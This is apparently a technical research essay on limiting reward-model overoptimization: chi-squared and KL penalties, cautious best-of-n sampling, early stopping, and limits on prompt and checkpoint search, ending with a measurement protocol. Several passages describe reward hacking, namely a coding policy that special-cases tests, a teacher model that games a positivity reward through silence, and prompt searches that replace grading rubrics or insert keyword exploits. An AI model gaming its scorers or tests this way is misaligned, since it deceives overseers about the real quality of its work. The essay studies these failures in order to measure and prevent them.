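### Chi-squared divergence and pessimistic sampling

Chi-squared divergence (χ²) measures how far a new policy is from the base policy, and it grows quickly when rare outputs become much more likely. It is the average of (r − 1)² over the base policy's answers, where r is an answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the base policy. This equals the average of r over the new policy's answers, minus 1. KL divergence is the average of log r over the same answers.

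| Change in how often an output appears | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 75% | 0.55 | 1.3 |
| 1 in a million to 1% | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1 in a billion to 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10¹⁸ to 0.001% | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |

The first change is nearly seven times as large as the second by KL divergence, but the second is 75 times as large as the first by chi-squared divergence. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) points out that the KL penalty on an output grows in proportion to its log-ratio, while the chi-squared penalty grows exponentially with it.

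The last two rows are policies from the discussion of catastrophic Goodhart, and a chi-squared limit rules them out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no policy can change the average of any score by more than

σ · √χ²

where σ is the score's standard deviation under the base policy. The limit applies to heavy-tailed scores too, as long as σ is finite.

Huang and colleagues, in their 2025 work on best-of-n, build a sampling method on this penalty. The policy that maximizes the average score minus (w/2) · χ² is

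p(y) = p_base(y) · max(0, (score(y) − s)/w)

where the cut-off s makes the probabilities sum to one. The multiplier rises in a straight line with the score, whereas the tilted policy's multiplier rises exponentially. For scores from 0 to 1 and w = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely. A KL penalty of the same weight could allow a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

One method draws an answer, accepts it with a probability proportional to its multiplier, and otherwise draws another. Extra draws raise the chance that some answer is accepted without making the test stricter. In trials on GSM8K with an open reward model, best-of-n lost accuracy at large n, while this method's accuracy levelled off.

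### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that Huang and colleagues' method is too conservative, since it restrains every unusual answer equally. Their alternative, called caution, changes the scores instead of the sampling. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers from the base policy. The network predicts poorly on unfamiliar answers, so its squared error serves as a measure of doubt:

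cautious score = reward − λ · prediction error

The answer with the highest cautious score wins. The table shows accuracy for a three-billion-parameter Llama model at the best n and at n = 512:

| Test | Reward model alone | Caution penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
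| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline in accuracy. It raised accuracy by 9.6 points at 512 draws and by 3.3 points when each method uses its best n. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative, and it matches a comparison of caution's best accuracy with the plain method's accuracy at 512 draws. Accuracy with caution fell slightly at the end, although the paper's text describes it as rising throughout.

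On the two harder tests, selecting by the penalty alone, without the reward model, worked best. This picks the most typical answer, so part of the penalty's benefit may come from favouring answers in the expected format. In one case, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000. With the penalty, that solution fell to 996th, and a short, correct solution in the required format rose from 976th to first.

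In a separate set of GSM8K runs, final accuracy was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. The method also works less well if the network predicts the activations too accurately, because its errors are then small even on unfamiliar answers. The penalty only discourages unfamiliar answers, so it doesn't protect against a scorer that overrates something the model writes all the time.

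### KL penalties, early stopping and resets

A KL penalty in training discourages the policy from moving away from the reference model but doesn't limit how far it can move. Korbak and colleagues show in theory why some penalty is needed, since maximizing reward alone drives the policy to a degenerate distribution. Cohen and colleagues had trouble finding a penalty that worked. Once their model discovered a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed a fixed penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the model from learning anything. They therefore built the limit into the network, which takes a KL budget as an input and can't exceed it.

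The log(pM) rule can't set a hard budget without a value for p. The evidence that penalties help is mixed. Gao and colleagues found no gain over early stopping in their runs, while Ackermann and colleagues found clear gains.

Early stopping limits the number of updates and so, indirectly, how far the model moves from its starting point. Stopping at the right time requires a second score that the training doesn't optimize, and choosing the checkpoint that does best on that score inflates it. With 20 checkpoints and a test of 200 pass-or-fail items, the inflation can reach 8.7 points. Early stopping also fails if the second score shares the training score's mistakes, as it did when Liu and colleagues' policies learned to produce outputs that both judges overrated.

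In the theory of reference resets, Huang and colleagues describe a problem with any fixed reference. A policy can get within 0.01 of the best possible score only if the penalty's weight is on the order of 0.01 or less, and a penalty that weak hardly restrains the policy on the way. Resets avoid this problem but don't limit the policy's total distance from the original base policy, so a developer who uses them has to measure that distance separately.

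### Does a KL limit only regulate phrasing?

Some critics object that a KL penalty mainly keeps the text natural. The model could write fluent, ordinary paragraphs that lead to a bad plan and receive almost no penalty.

Suppose a coding model writes a 2,000-token answer. Near the start it either solves the problem or special-cases the tests, and the base policy chooses this exploit once in 1,000 answers. A new policy always chooses the exploit and otherwise writes exactly what the base policy would write after that choice. Its divergence from the base policy is ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, all from the few tokens that settle the plan. A second policy solves the problem honestly but is slightly more formal throughout, which adds 0.01 nats per token, or 20 nats in total. A 10-nat limit on total divergence would therefore allow the exploit but rule out the more formal style.

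The objection is partly right. KL divergence measures how rare the new plan was, but does not measure its consequences. A budget below 6.9 nats prevents the policy from using the exploit every time, but 2.8 nats is enough to use it half the time. Keeping the rate below 1% would require a budget of 0.014 nats, which would rule out almost any useful training. Per-token figures make the problem even harder to see, since 6.9 nats over 2,000 tokens is only about 0.003 nats per token.

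Cohen and colleagues observed something similar in training. Their model played a teacher in a 256-token conversation, with the open model Mixtral as both the student and the base policy. The reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies earned 0.5, the reward for a neutral reply. The first few silences used much of the budget, but after them more silence was likely under the base policy, so continuing used little more. With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time.

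GPT-3.5, as the judge, preferred the base policy's teaching to the 10-nat policy's in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat policy's in 89%. Making conversations longer with the same total budget didn't weaken the effect. Empty replies were about as frequent as in shorter conversations with 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The scorer was crude, and the team discarded one of its seven runs because that run had learned too little, but the experiment shows that a fairly small total budget can be enough for a lasting change of strategy.

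They also give a theoretical reason. A base model that imitates people can't be certain what people would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to simple behaviour that no person would choose. Training can then amplify that behaviour with only a small penalty. They propose a base policy that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person would give it, and asks for help when the models disagree. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a policy for a large model.

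### Chi-squared penalties in training

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for training with a chi-squared penalty. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true score under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) ]

With r = 0.8, a chi-squared divergence of 1.33 and a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation, the true score must rise by at least 0.38 standard deviations. If the divergence is 100, the formula guarantees an improvement only when the proxy gains more than 6 standard deviations. Using the formula requires an estimate of r, which requires some true scores.

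They tested penalties on the policy's choice of action at each step and on its occupancy, which is how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. The table gives the median true score of five runs at the best penalty weight, and higher is better:

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
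| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chat answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Switching from an action penalty to an occupancy penalty usually helped more than switching from KL to chi-squared. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the base policy's actions, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. For a single chat answer, action and occupancy penalties are the same, and the chi-squared penalty led KL by 0.13, which is less than the spread between the KL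 runs (0.27).

The test favours the penalties, because the team used the true score to pick the best weight for each one. Occupancy is also hard to measure. The team trained another network to estimate it, and an error in that network would weaken the limit. The distinction should matter more for language models that act over many turns than for those that give one answer.

### Limits on prompt and checkpoint search

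Held-out sets, limits on queries and caps on edits each restrict something different in a search.

Scoring the winner on a held-out set corrects its inflated score but doesn't detect an exploit that works on every case. The keyword passage in Wahi's production loop would have received high scores from the same judge on new cases too, so the held-out test needs a different scorer as well as different items.

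A held-out set also becomes less reliable with use, because each result helps steer the search. Limiting the number of queries slows this decline. By Russo and Zou's bound, k yes-or-no answers inflate the final score by at most σ · √(2k · ln 2), where σ is the standard error of the score. To keep inflation below 5 points at a pass rate near 50%, a search can use one such answer from a 200-item test or 14 from a 2,000-item test. Reporting the exact score on 2,000 items can reveal up to 11 bits per query, so reporting only whether the candidate beat the current version by a set margin is safer.

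Edit caps limit how much of a prompt each round can change. Locking the scoring rubric would have stopped the search that replaced the rubric with a placeholder, and a ban on deletions would have preserved the tax rules. A cap also gives reviewers less to read, so they can more easily find and delete exploitative instructions. It doesn't limit how much behaviour changes, since a three-word edit can switch every answer to French. Even in theory, a cap limits overfitting only weakly, because twenty freely chosen tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold 312 bits, enough to record the answers to many test items.

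A developer could limit changes in behaviour directly by sampling answers under the new prompt, computing their probabilities under the old and new prompts, and rejecting the edit if the average log-ratio is too high. This check should also track the rates of known exploits, because in the coding example a prompt made an exploit 100 times as likely with an average log-ratio of only 0.04 nats.

The same precautions apply to choosing checkpoints. A team can fix the selection rule before training, record every checkpoint it scores, and evaluate only the selected one on a final test set.

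### A measurement protocol

The following protocol combines parts of these methods. It is untested as a whole, although experiments have used most of its parts separately.

1. Fix a baseline. The developer saves one set of weights, one system prompt (or none), the sampling settings and a list of user requests, and measures every later stage against them. The baseline should sample from its full distribution. If its settings cut off unlikely tokens, one such token in a later answer makes the KL divergence infinite.

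2. Measure KL divergence end to end, where log-probabilities are available. For answers that the finished pipeline shows to users, the developer averages the log-ratio between the trained, prompted model and the baseline. If best-of-n comes last, adding log n − (n − 1)/n gives an upper bound on the total. With n = 16 and an average log-ratio of 24 nats on the selected answers, the total is at most 25.8 nats. The average must use the selected answers, because the model's typical answers may have a different log-ratio. The result should be a total per answer, with the answer's length beside it.

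3. Measure effective n after each stage. The developer draws perhaps 1,000 baseline answers to each request, scores them, and finds the k at which best-of-k would match the stage's average proxy score. If even k = 1,000 falls short, the report should say "above 1,000".

4. Apply an independent score at every stage, including checkpoint choice and prompt edits. No selecting step should use this score. If the team starts using it to make decisions, it needs another one for reporting.

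Effective n also has to be measured across the whole pipeline, because multiplying the values for separate steps can understate it. Suppose baseline scores follow a bell curve. Training raises the average by 1.5 standard deviations and a new prompt adds 0.5, both without changing the curve's width, and best-of-16 adds 1.77. Measured separately, the steps have effective n values of about 9, 2 and 16, which multiply to 288. Together they raise the average by 3.77 standard deviations, which would take about 7,000 baseline draws to match.

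The third and fourth measurements also allow a fair comparison between methods. If a trained model has an effective n of 200 on the proxy score, the developer can compare its independent score with that of best-of-200 from the baseline. A lower score for the trained model means that training has exploited the scorer's mistakes more than sampling did at the same proxy score. It also helps to read a sample of the outputs, which is how Liu and colleagues found their policy's invented refusals.
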